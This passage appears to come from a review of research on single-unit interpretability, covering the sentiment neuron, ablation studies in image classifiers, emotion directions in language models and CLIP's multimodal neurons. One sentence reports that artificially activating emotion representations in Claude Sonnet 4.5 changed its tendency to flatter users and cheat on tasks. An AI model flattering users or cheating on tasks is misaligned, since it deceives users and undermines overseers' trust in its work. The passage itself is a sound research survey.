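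Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on the film review sentences. When they instead deleted units in order of weight, starting with the highest, the last 100 or so still matched the neuron. A great deal of information about sentiment therefore lies outside the neuron, but it is still unusual because it alone does nearly as well as 100 randomly chosen units. A network they trained themselves developed a similar neuron with the opposite sign, so the original was not an accident of one training run.

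In another test, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film review sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The units' values at the end of a text depend heavily on its last few words. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was hardly affected. This fits Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which may differ from the reviewer's overall verdict.

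However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the inputs to a classifier, leaving the network itself unchanged. They then retrained the classifier, so it could learn to rely on other units. Their result shows that the other units carry enough information to classify reviews, but not whether the network needs the unit to predict text. To test that, they would have had to fix the unit at its average while the network was running and measure how much worse its predictions became.

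### How both results can hold

A unit can be informative and influential and still be dispensable. Suppose a network has five units that respond to sentiment. After a positive text, unit A is at +1 and units B, C, D and E are each at +0.5. A negative text reverses all the signs. The network adds the five values and writes "great" as its next word if the sum is above zero and "awful" if it is below.

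The sum is +3 after a positive text and −3 after a negative one. The value of A alone is enough to classify every text. If an experimenter deletes A, the sums become +2 and −2, and the network still outputs the same words. A new classifier trained on the other four units also classifies every text correctly.

Now the experimenter holds A at −1 and lets the network write with no earlier text. The other four units are still at 0, so the sum is −1 and the network writes "awful". After the network reads that word, the other units each move to −0.5 and the sum falls to −3. A changed the other units through the text it caused. If the network has already read a positive text, however, the other units add up to +2. Holding A at −1 then gives a sum of +1, and the network still writes "great". The effect of driving a unit therefore depends on the state of the other units, and it is easier to change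 the output when there is no earlier text.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who say that a unit represents some property X may have any of four kinds of evidence in mind.

- Tracking: the unit's activation changes with X. The quote cells and the two humps for the IMDB reviews are examples.
- Readout: an observer can recover X from the unit's activation, as with the threshold that classified 92.30% of reviews.
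- Driving: setting the unit's activation changes the system's output in the direction of X, as in the generated reviews.
- Removal: deleting the unit damages the system's ability to deal with X. The sentiment neuron failed the version of this test that used a retrained classifier, and the version inside the running network remains open.

A unit can track a feature without giving a good readout of it. The imaginary ImageNet unit from the previous section tracks its class well, but most of the images that make it fire show something else. A good readout also does not mean that the network uses the unit. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) found groups of units in image classifiers that gave a good readout of a class, but deleting them did not affect the network's ability to identify that class.

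Finding that a unit can be deleted with little effect is also weak evidence that it is unimportant, because other units may duplicate it. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises this problem with deleting units one at a time. Deleting all the copies together would avoid it, but the experimenter first has to find them.

### Sentiment as a direction

Current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads a long list of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back to the list. Researchers usually look for sentiment in this list as a direction, a weighted combination of many units. A sentiment neuron would be the special case in which only one unit has a nonzero weight. Radford and colleagues suggested that their network, an LSTM, might have favored storing a concept in a single cell because the gates that control its memory act on each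 cell separately.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that in a range of models a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Intervening on this direction changed the models' behavior on toy tasks and real film reviews.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract a model's average activations over negative texts from its average activations over positive texts. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes adding a direction of this kind to three small models while they processed 50 emotionally neutral prompts. This shifted all three toward positive output on average, while subtracting the direction shifted 70% to 84% of the prompts toward negative output, depending on the model. This is the same kind of test as holding the sentiment neuron at +1 or −1, with a measured success rate.

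In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) found a direction without using positive or negative labels. Radwan collected about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, including anger, joy and neutral, averaged a model's activations for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differ most. Removing this direction from every layer reduced accuracy on film review sentences by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 points in three models, and the last fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Removing a random direction reduced accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

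These losses are far larger than those from deleting the sentiment neuron. Both tests measure a classifier's accuracy rather than the model's own answers, but their results are not comparable. Radwan trained the classifier on the intact model's activations and did not retrain it after the removal. A classifier that relies on the removed direction will fail even if the same information remains elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained theirs after the deletion, so it could use any information that remained.

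Radwan also found that adding the direction steered the output of Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect on Qwen and Gemma models, although sentiment could be read from the direction in all four families. This may be due to how Radwan found the direction, since other researchers have steered Qwen models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed a direction in two small Qwen models from texts labeled with eight emotions. Without correction, this direction changed the models' answers less than the strongest of 50 random directions did. After they subtracted the main pattern that neutral texts have in common, it changed the answers more than any of the random directions. A direction computed from texts labeled positive or negative had the largest effect.

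Khan and colleagues also ran the missing test by removing the entire space spanned by the eight emotion directions from the running model and scoring the model's own answers. Accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one, while removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But the emotion space holds far more of the model's activity than a random space does, so removing it disturbs the model much more. When they removed only enough of it to match the size of the random disturbance, the extra loss on tweets shrank to 2.39 and 1.10 points. On film reviews, the extra loss was below 0.7 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

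Judging from the average sizes that Khan and colleagues report, the matched test removed only about two fifths of the emotion component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger one, to match the random disturbance. It therefore probably understates how much the models depend on the emotion directions, while full removal probably overstates it.

Large models also have directions for emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Khan and colleagues, artificially activating these representations changed the model's preferences and its tendency to flatter users and cheat on tasks. Single neurons can also have strong effects in current models, as the entity cells discussed below show.

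## Deleting class-selective units from image classifiers

Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs and left the network itself intact. Researchers usually delete units inside the network when they study image classifiers. Because the images have class labels, they can also compare each unit's selectivity with the damage caused by deleting it. Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and Botvinick did this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* and found that highly selective units were no more important than other units, and in one network were less important. Other researchers have since disputed what this result means.

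### Selectivity and damage

Morcos and colleagues used three networks: a small one with two hidden layers that classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer network that sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed each unit's class selectivity index, then set the unit's activation to zero for every test image and measured how much the network's loss rose. The loss, which training minimizes, rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

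They then calculated a rank correlation between selectivity and damage, which would be 1 if damage always rose with selectivity and −1 if it always fell. For the MNIST network it was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance, and many highly selective units could be deleted with little effect. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, deleting selective maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

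Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance, because units in later layers are more selective and deleting them does less damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore also looked at each layer separately. In the CIFAR-10 network, nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

They suggested that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them or computing their preferred inputs may mislead researchers. But they had not measured selectivity for features, so they could not say whether the result holds for units that respond to an edge, a texture or a part of an object. The imaginary fur unit, for example, has a low index but may be very useful to the network. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which deleting the units most selective for the orientation of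 edges harmed classification more than deleting less selective ones.

### Networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some networks do well on new images while others do well only on their training images. They produced the second kind by shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images. A network can learn the shuffled labels only by memorizing them, since nothing in an image predicts a random label.

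They then deleted more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. They attribute this to memorization using more of a network's capacity, which makes a random deletion more likely to hit something the network needs.

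This relationship could help researchers choose between networks without a separate set of test images. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with different settings, robustness to deletion had a correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

Two common training techniques affect how much a network depends on single units. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training, using their average and spread over a batch of images. Networks with batch normalization withstood deletion much better and had far fewer highly selective feature maps, although the average map carried more information about the classes. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, and it protected networks against deletion only up to about that fraction. Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorizing network can still perform well under dropout if it copies information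 into a few extra units, and that training doesn't favor more copies than dropout requires.

These experiments deleted units at random, so they show that networks that generalize better depend less on any particular unit, but not that selective units are more dispensable than others. The evidence that they are is the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by deleting it, and that evidence also has a weakness.

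### What an average over 1,000 classes hides

The damage in that correlation is averaged over all classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose unit A responds only to ambulances, and deleting it lowers the network's accuracy on ambulances from 80% to zero. The network now gets 40 more images wrong, so overall accuracy falls by 40 / 50,000, or 0.08 percentage points. Suppose unit B responds a little to everything, and deleting it makes the network misclassify one more image in a quarter of the classes. That is 250 more errors, so overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points.

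By this measure, unit B is six times as important as unit A. But deleting A leaves the network unable to recognize ambulances at all, while deleting B loses no more than one image in 50 from any class. Deleting a unit that matters to only one class can never lower overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, even if the network depends on it completely for that class. Overall accuracy falls even less if other classes gain. If deleting A also corrected 40 pictures of vans and fire engines that the network had been calling ambulances, overall accuracy would not change.

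Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found units like A in real networks. One network, an AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and they tested it on 200 photographs of each. Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. The network correctly classified 76 fewer photographs in those two classes, about half of the overall drop of roughly 146.

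Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced accuracy on fountains and hot springs. No single deletion in the network's last three convolutional layers lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. In the last of these layers, however, more than half the units, when deleted individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, with some units that matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

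Zhou and colleagues confirmed that deleting more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. This is compatible with their other finding, that a unit's selectivity is a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy its deletion causes in any one class.

With 365 classes, accuracy on some class will always drop a little by chance when a unit is deleted, so reporting only the largest drop exaggerates the effect. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes, deleted one of the resulting random mixtures of units, and rotated back. The largest class drops were smaller for the mixtures than for the network's own units, so the damage to particular classes is partly specific to the units.

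A unit's selectivity is only a rough guide to which class its deletion will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class, then tested it on networks that were not in its training data. It was right for 38% of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Averaging also cannot explain all of the original result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so deleting a unit that ruins one class can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would show in the average. Yet the CIFAR-10 network had the strongest negative correlation. In its early layers, the class-selective maps do seem to have been less important than the others.

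### Deleting groups of units

Zhou and colleagues also deleted several units in a row, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, deleting five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to VGG-16, a larger network that sorts photographs into the same 365 scenes. They measured the network's accuracy at telling one class from all the others on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50%. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced this accuracy. They ranked the units using training images and measured the loss of accuracy using other images, so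 the results do not just reflect units that looked important by chance.

For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, trees and houses. The table gives the network's accuracy after different deletions.

| Units deleted from the layer of 512 | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
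| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Deleting the top four units lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. Results for other classes were similar. When the 20 most important units for a class were deleted, the network could recognize that class only 53.0% of the time on average.

It would still be wrong to call these 20 "ski resort units". If each of the 365 classes has 20 important units in a layer of 512, each unit is important to about 14 classes on average. The snow unit presumably helps with other snowy scenes as well. Bau and colleagues found that the responses of units that matter to many classes match nameable concepts better than those of units that matter to one class or none. A shared snow unit would have a modest class selectivity index.

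In an image generator, the same experiment can show directly what a unit does, because the output is a picture. Bau and colleagues took a network that had learned to produce pictures of churches and their surroundings, found the 20 units that best matched trees in its pictures, and fixed them at zero. Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden.

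They also set 20 door units to a high activation at chosen places. This often added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it, and worked especially well where there was already a window. It almost never added a door to a tree or the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the other units' activations there, as it did in the imaginary network with five sentiment units.

About half the trees remained after the deletion, so other units must also help to draw them. Similarly, one unit in a kitchen generator was active mostly when the picture contained a large window, and a threshold on its activation predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy. But the network also drew many windows while the unit was inactive.

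### Training networks with less selectivity

Deletion tests only whether a finished network uses its selective units. It cannot show whether the network would have done as well if it had never developed them. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos changed the quantity that training minimizes to

loss = classification error − α × S

where S is the average class selectivity index, taken over the units of each layer and then over the layers. If α is positive, training rewards selectivity. If α is negative, training penalizes it, and the size of α sets how strongly. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for their classes.

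| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | 2 points higher |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20-fold | About 2 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About 1 point lower |

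A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. A moderate penalty on selectivity during training reduced the average to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy significantly even at the smallest reward, and a large reward reduced it to about 25%.

A network could avoid the penalty and stay selective by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units. In the lamp and bed example, neither of the rotated units responds only to lamps, but their sum does. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. It was more selective than single units, but it too became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty removed some selectivity from the network altogether. In the last two convolutional layers,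 however, the best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. These layers feed the output, and some class information has to be available there in a form that the output can use.

This result is stronger than the one from deletion because it applies to the whole training process and does not depend on which units an experimenter chooses to delete. But it has the same limit, because the penalty acted on selectivity for classes, and a network could satisfy it with units for fur, wheels and snow that each serve many classes.

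If networks do not need class-selective units, it is odd that they develop so many. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell over the next few epochs and settled in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part.

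Deleting selective units from the early and middle parts of the network did more damage in the first epochs than later, but even then it did less damage than deleting random units. In the last part, deleting selective units did more damage than deleting random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied a penalty 20 times as strong as the one that had worked best for ResNet18, but only to the early and middle parts of the network. When the penalty was present from the start, the network was less accurate for the rest of training. When they introduced it after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. When they removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

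They conclude that class-selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from the start of training, when the network needed them. They suspect that a new network behaves almost like a single linear function, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together and the later layers rely on those in the earlier ones. This is supported by the activations in early and late layers, which were very similar in the first epochs and much less so afterwards. They do not know why training suffers without this phase. One possibility is that such a strong penalty on selectivity disrupts the first epoch in other ways, since both penalizing and rewarding selectivity made the network favor some classes over others in its early predictions.

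On this account, a unit can respond reliably to one class, and so deserve its label, although the finished network hardly uses it.

### Duplicates and joint effects

Deleting a single unit can make it seem less important than it is if other units duplicate it, but it can also make the unit seem more important. Suppose a network recognizes beds with the help of two units and loses 20 points of accuracy on bedrooms without both. How much accuracy it loses when only one is deleted depends on how the next layer combines them.

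| How the next layer uses the units | Points lost without unit 1 | Points lost without unit 2 | Points lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Each adds its own share | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| It needs both | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Deleting both units together causes a 20-point drop in all three cases, but the drops from deleting each unit alone add up to 0, 20 or 40 points. An experimenter who deletes units one at a time would conclude that the pair is useless in the first case and would count its effect twice in the last.

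Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues confirmed in 2018 that selective units matter little when deleted one at a time, but that selectivity appeared to be beneficial when they deleted many units together. There are too many possible groups to try them all, since a layer of 512 units has about 131,000 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. Building up a group one unit at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did, can miss a pair of exact duplicates because deleting either one alone does nothing.

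The result also depends on whether the experimenter retrains the network after the deletion. Deletion alone measures how much the network currently uses a unit, while the damage that remains after retraining shows what the network could not replace. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested this on individual connection weights. When they removed the largest 10% of the weights, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below the original even after retraining. The lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed other groups of large weights, retraining restored nearly all the accuracy.

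Weight size, like selectivity, was a poor guide to importance. When Chen and colleagues deleted weights one at a time, at most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% whose deletion did the most damage, compared with 10% expected by chance.

### Zero or the average

Morcos and colleagues deleted units by fixing them at zero in all their experiments. In their CIFAR-10 networks, fixing a unit at its average did significantly more damage, even though this seems gentler because it keeps the unit at its usual level.

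They do not explain the difference, but it may come from how a ReLU unit works. Suppose a selective unit has an activation of 10 for dogs, which make up a tenth of the images, and 0 for everything else, so its average is 1. Fixing it at 0 changes nothing for 90% of the images. Fixing it at 1 removes most of the dog signal and also adds a faint dog signal to every other image.

Zero is far from the usual activation of an unselective unit that is always active, such as the earlier one that hovers around 5. Setting units to zero therefore disrupts unselective units more than selective ones. This difference, rather than what the units contribute, may explain part of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. Repeating the correlation with averages in place of zeros would test this, but Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods only for deletions of many units at once.

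### The Donkey Kong transistor

Deleting a unit can also make it appear to have a function that it does not have. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers fully understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation. Then they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started.

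For 1,565 transistors, removal had no effect on any of the three games, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two. By the logic of a deletion experiment, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would count as a Donkey Kong transistor.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and Donkey Kong happens to be the only one of the three games that depends on that circuit. A fourth game might have needed the same transistor. They add that deletion would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as a single kind of addition, instead of running a whole game.

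The label "bed unit" is better supported than "Donkey Kong transistor" because two kinds of evidence agree. The photographs that most excite the unit show beds, and the classes that lose the most accuracy when it is deleted are mostly places with beds. Nobody had a comparable reason to connect the transistor with Donkey Kong. But if Zhou and colleagues had looked only at which classes lost accuracy, and the dataset had included bedrooms but not youth hostels or hotel rooms, they might well have mistakenly called it a bedroom unit.

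### Grandmother cells that do nothing

A selective cell might also be a by-product that nothing else in the system uses. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that such cells exist in the brain but doubt that they help anyone recognize anything. They imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. Before serving, the machine turns a light a different color for each food. The light is perfectly selective, but the machine would serve the same food without it.

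Thomas and French distinguish three ways in which grandmother cells could be wired. "Dead-end" cells receive signals from the cells that recognize grandmother but send none on to the cells that control speech and movement. "Bottleneck" cells carry nearly all the signals to those later cells, so a person who lost them could no longer recognize grandmother but could still recognize everyone else. "Integrated" cells send signals forward alongside a large group of less selective cells, whose signals would be enough on their own. Thomas and French consider this last arrangement the most likely.

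Their main evidence is a study that Thomas published with two colleagues in 2002. It used recordings of 219 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from pictures of other things. The team gave the recordings to a Kohonen network, a simple artificial network that groups similar patterns together, and it correctly classified whether the monkey had seen a tree 83% of the time. Performance did not fall significantly when the team left out the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things, but it fell sharply when they left out 49 neurons that responded to both categories and preferred one.

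The selective neurons probably contributed little because each responded to only a few pictures. None responded to every picture in its category, so most were silent on most trials. The less selective neurons each provided weak evidence on many trials, and their combined evidence was reliable.

The team removed numbers from the input of an artificial classifier, not neurons from a monkey. The result therefore does not show which neurons the monkey's own brain relies on, although Thomas and French present it as evidence about what the cells cause. Donnelly and Roegiest's test of the sentiment neuron has the same limit. The 219 neurons are also a tiny sample of the region.

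Thomas and French also argue that if bottleneck cells existed, brain damage should sometimes leave a person unable to recognize one relative or one kind of animal. They know of no such case, and a review of 79 cases describes losses of whole categories, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. To the objection that strokes destroy too much tissue to show this, they reply that the damage in early Alzheimer's disease can be very limited. However, a small injury would remove recognition of only one person if the cells for that person were grouped together and separate from the cells for everyone else. Thomas and French argue that the cells for one thing would be close together, because neighboring cells in the cortex often have similar preferences. By the same reasoning, the cells for grandmother's sister would be next to the cells for grandmother, and the same injury could damage both.

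### Language and audio models

Researchers now delete far larger groups of selective units in language models, where selectivity usually does predict how much damage the deletion causes. Leavitt and Morcos mention an early example, a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues in which deleting units selective for linguistic features caused more damage than deleting less selective ones.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a human brain. They gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words and found the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. They counted units at the output of every layer, so a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072. Then they deleted the most selective units in ten of the models and, as a control, the same number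 of randomly chosen units.

Deleting the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in a model of that size, clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests. Deleting random units had little effect. With the top 1% deleted, the models could no longer complete the phrase "The quick brown fox". One repeated "fool" over and over, but it still completed the phrase correctly when a random 1% of its units were deleted instead.

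Units that distinguish sentences from nonsense most strongly may also be unusually active in general, and deleting very active units disturbs a model more, whatever they represent. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applied similar deletions to 16 models, looking for units involved in social reasoning and mathematics, and compared them with deletions of random units and of the least active ones. Deleting the least active units is bound to do little, so this comparison does not rule out general activity as the explanation either. A stricter control would delete units that are just as active but have no preference for the task.

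It is also hard to show that a deletion harms only language, because a model that can only write "fool" will fail almost any test in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues found some evidence of specificity within the same set of tests, where deletion impaired judgments of grammaticality and sentiment much more than performance on two tasks that involve drawing inferences. They also looked for units selective for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts. Deleting these units had a specific effect in only three and four of the ten models, respectively.

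Deleting a narrower group of neurons can have a narrower effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified neurons in Llama 3 that were important for parts of speech, deleted them, and counted how often the part of speech changed. It changed for 46.3% of verbs and 59.2% of adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% after random deletions.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, deleted units from a model trained on unlabeled sound recordings. They calculated how often each of its 36,864 neurons was active for each class of sound and picked out those active mainly for a few classes. In recordings of actors speaking with different emotions, 22 of these neurons were common to anger and happiness. Fixing them at zero lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed accuracy on the others only slightly. Deleting 22 random neurons had smaller and more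 scattered effects.

Anger and happiness are opposite moods, but people express both with energetic speech. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of arousal. If so, the neurons, like the fur unit, are selective for a feature that more than one class shares.

In their experiment on music, by contrast, accuracy on country and pop improved when they deleted 26 neurons that classical music and jazz had in common. They think the classifier had relied too heavily on these neurons and therefore misclassified some country and pop recordings. Deleting 26 random neurons changed nothing. The test shows only that the classes compete, so weakening the evidence for one can help another, though an experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the 26 neurons were harmful.

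Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a small language model in which redundancy is easier to see. Many of its units each compute an explicit logical combination of two signals, such as "A and not B", and a person can interpret a few of these units directly. Oskin found that the model uses the features these few units track but can do without any single unit.

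## CLIP's Spider-Man neuron

In January 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, an image-recognition system trained on captions instead of class labels. Two months later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of CLIP's units respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing, much as the Halle Berry cell does. The best-known of these units responds to Spider-Man.

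### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training makes each image's list more similar to the list for its own caption and less similar to the lists for other images' captions.

If the squares of the entries in each list sum to 1, the similarity of the two lists is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives (0.6, 0.8), its caption gives (0.8, 0.6), and the caption of another picture gives (1, 0). The photograph's similarities to the two captions are 0.96 and 0.6, and training widens the gap between these similarities. After training, CLIP can be used as a classifier by writing one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the caption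 most similar to the image.

Captioning pictures takes a lot of cultural knowledge, such as recognizing the sport and perhaps the player in a photograph taken at a stadium. Networks trained on text tend to group words by topic, and CLIP's caption network and image network have to produce matching outputs. Goh and colleagues therefore argue that either the caption network had to lose its topics or the image network had to develop visual counterparts. They found similar units in an earlier version that OpenAI had trained to predict text instead of matching images with captions, so the topics seem to come from learning with text and not from the matching task in particular.

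### The Spider-Man unit and the Halle Berry cell

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models, focusing on RN50x4, a medium-sized model. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit, number 244, by looking at the images that activated it most. The table compares it with the Halle Berry cell and with a unit for people in InceptionV1, which learned from class labels.

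| Input | Halle Berry cell | Spider-Man unit in CLIP | Person unit in InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces |
| Drawings | Drawings of Berry | Spider-Man in comics, and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The unit received the written words as images, without any input from the caption network. The image network had therefore learned to read English to some extent, although nobody had intended to teach it this.

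The Spider-Man unit resembles the Halle Berry cell less than it appears to in the table. The Halle Berry cell did not respond to other images of Catwoman, while the Spider-Man unit responds to ordinary spiders and to other characters from the films and comics. It might equally be a unit for things called "spider" and whatever appears alongside them. CLIP's *Star Wars* unit may be a closer match to a human cell, the one that fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Goh and colleagues found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

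Sheridan Feucht, who wrote *Neuron Interpretation* with David Bau, finds the comparison with the brain a little odd because CLIP has to map images to high-level meanings to succeed in training, and because the human findings are contentious. Feucht reports that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper on the Aniston neuron, later came to doubt that line of work. The training objective explains why CLIP's output is abstract, but it does not require any single neuron to respond to Spider-Man in all these forms, and Feucht agrees it is surprising that one does.

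In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues tested the comparison with brain scans of five people who had viewed 50 images 35 times each. For the scans and for each artificial network, they worked out which images produced similar patterns of activity, then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed. As a group, networks trained on images together with text or sound agreed better with the hippocampus than networks trained on images or text alone. CLIP by itself was not significantly better than a standard image classifier.

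The signal was also weak. The five people's patterns were not reliably similar across the whole hippocampus, so Choksi and colleagues used only the 30 small regions in each scan that responded most strongly. Each region contains many cells, so the result does not show that any CLIP unit behaves like a concept cell.

### What weaker activations mean

To estimate how many units a person can interpret, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 from the layer. For each, they looked at synthetic images from feature visualization, the photographs that activated the unit most, and the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. They judged 76% of the units interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which they could interpret, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

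The 76% is much higher than the share of AlexNet units that Gale and colleagues' participants found interpretable, but Goh and colleagues made the judgments themselves, allowed any kind of theme, and relied mainly on the inputs that activated each unit most strongly. They therefore also examined the whole range of activations for a few units.

For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, the researchers divided the range of activations into equal steps, collected about 650 images from across the range, and labeled each by hand without seeing its activation. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced lower activations. The most negative values, measured before the ReLU turns them into zero, came from images of musicians such as Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*,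 Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Because the labeled set contained only four images about black or gay rights, the researchers collected 20 more, which reliably produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

The 90% figure measures how often a very strong activation is a response to Trump, but not how often a picture of Trump produces one, as with AlexNet's butterfly unit. Goh and colleagues note this limit and partly address it with photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone, of whom Trump activated the unit most.

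Another unit responds to different kinds of images at different activation strengths. Goh and colleagues call it the East Africa unit, although the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa. They labeled more than 400 images for it and found that the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are far more common, came mostly from images of people of African descent.

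They suggest that this reflects how much evidence each kind of image provides. A flag is rare but is strong evidence of a region, while a person's appearance is visible in every picture of people but is only weak evidence of where the picture was taken. A researcher who looked only at the top images would call this a unit for national symbols and miss what it mostly responds to.

Other associations are offensive. One unit responds to words such as "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". An immigration unit responds to Latin America. OpenAI also reports a unit that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

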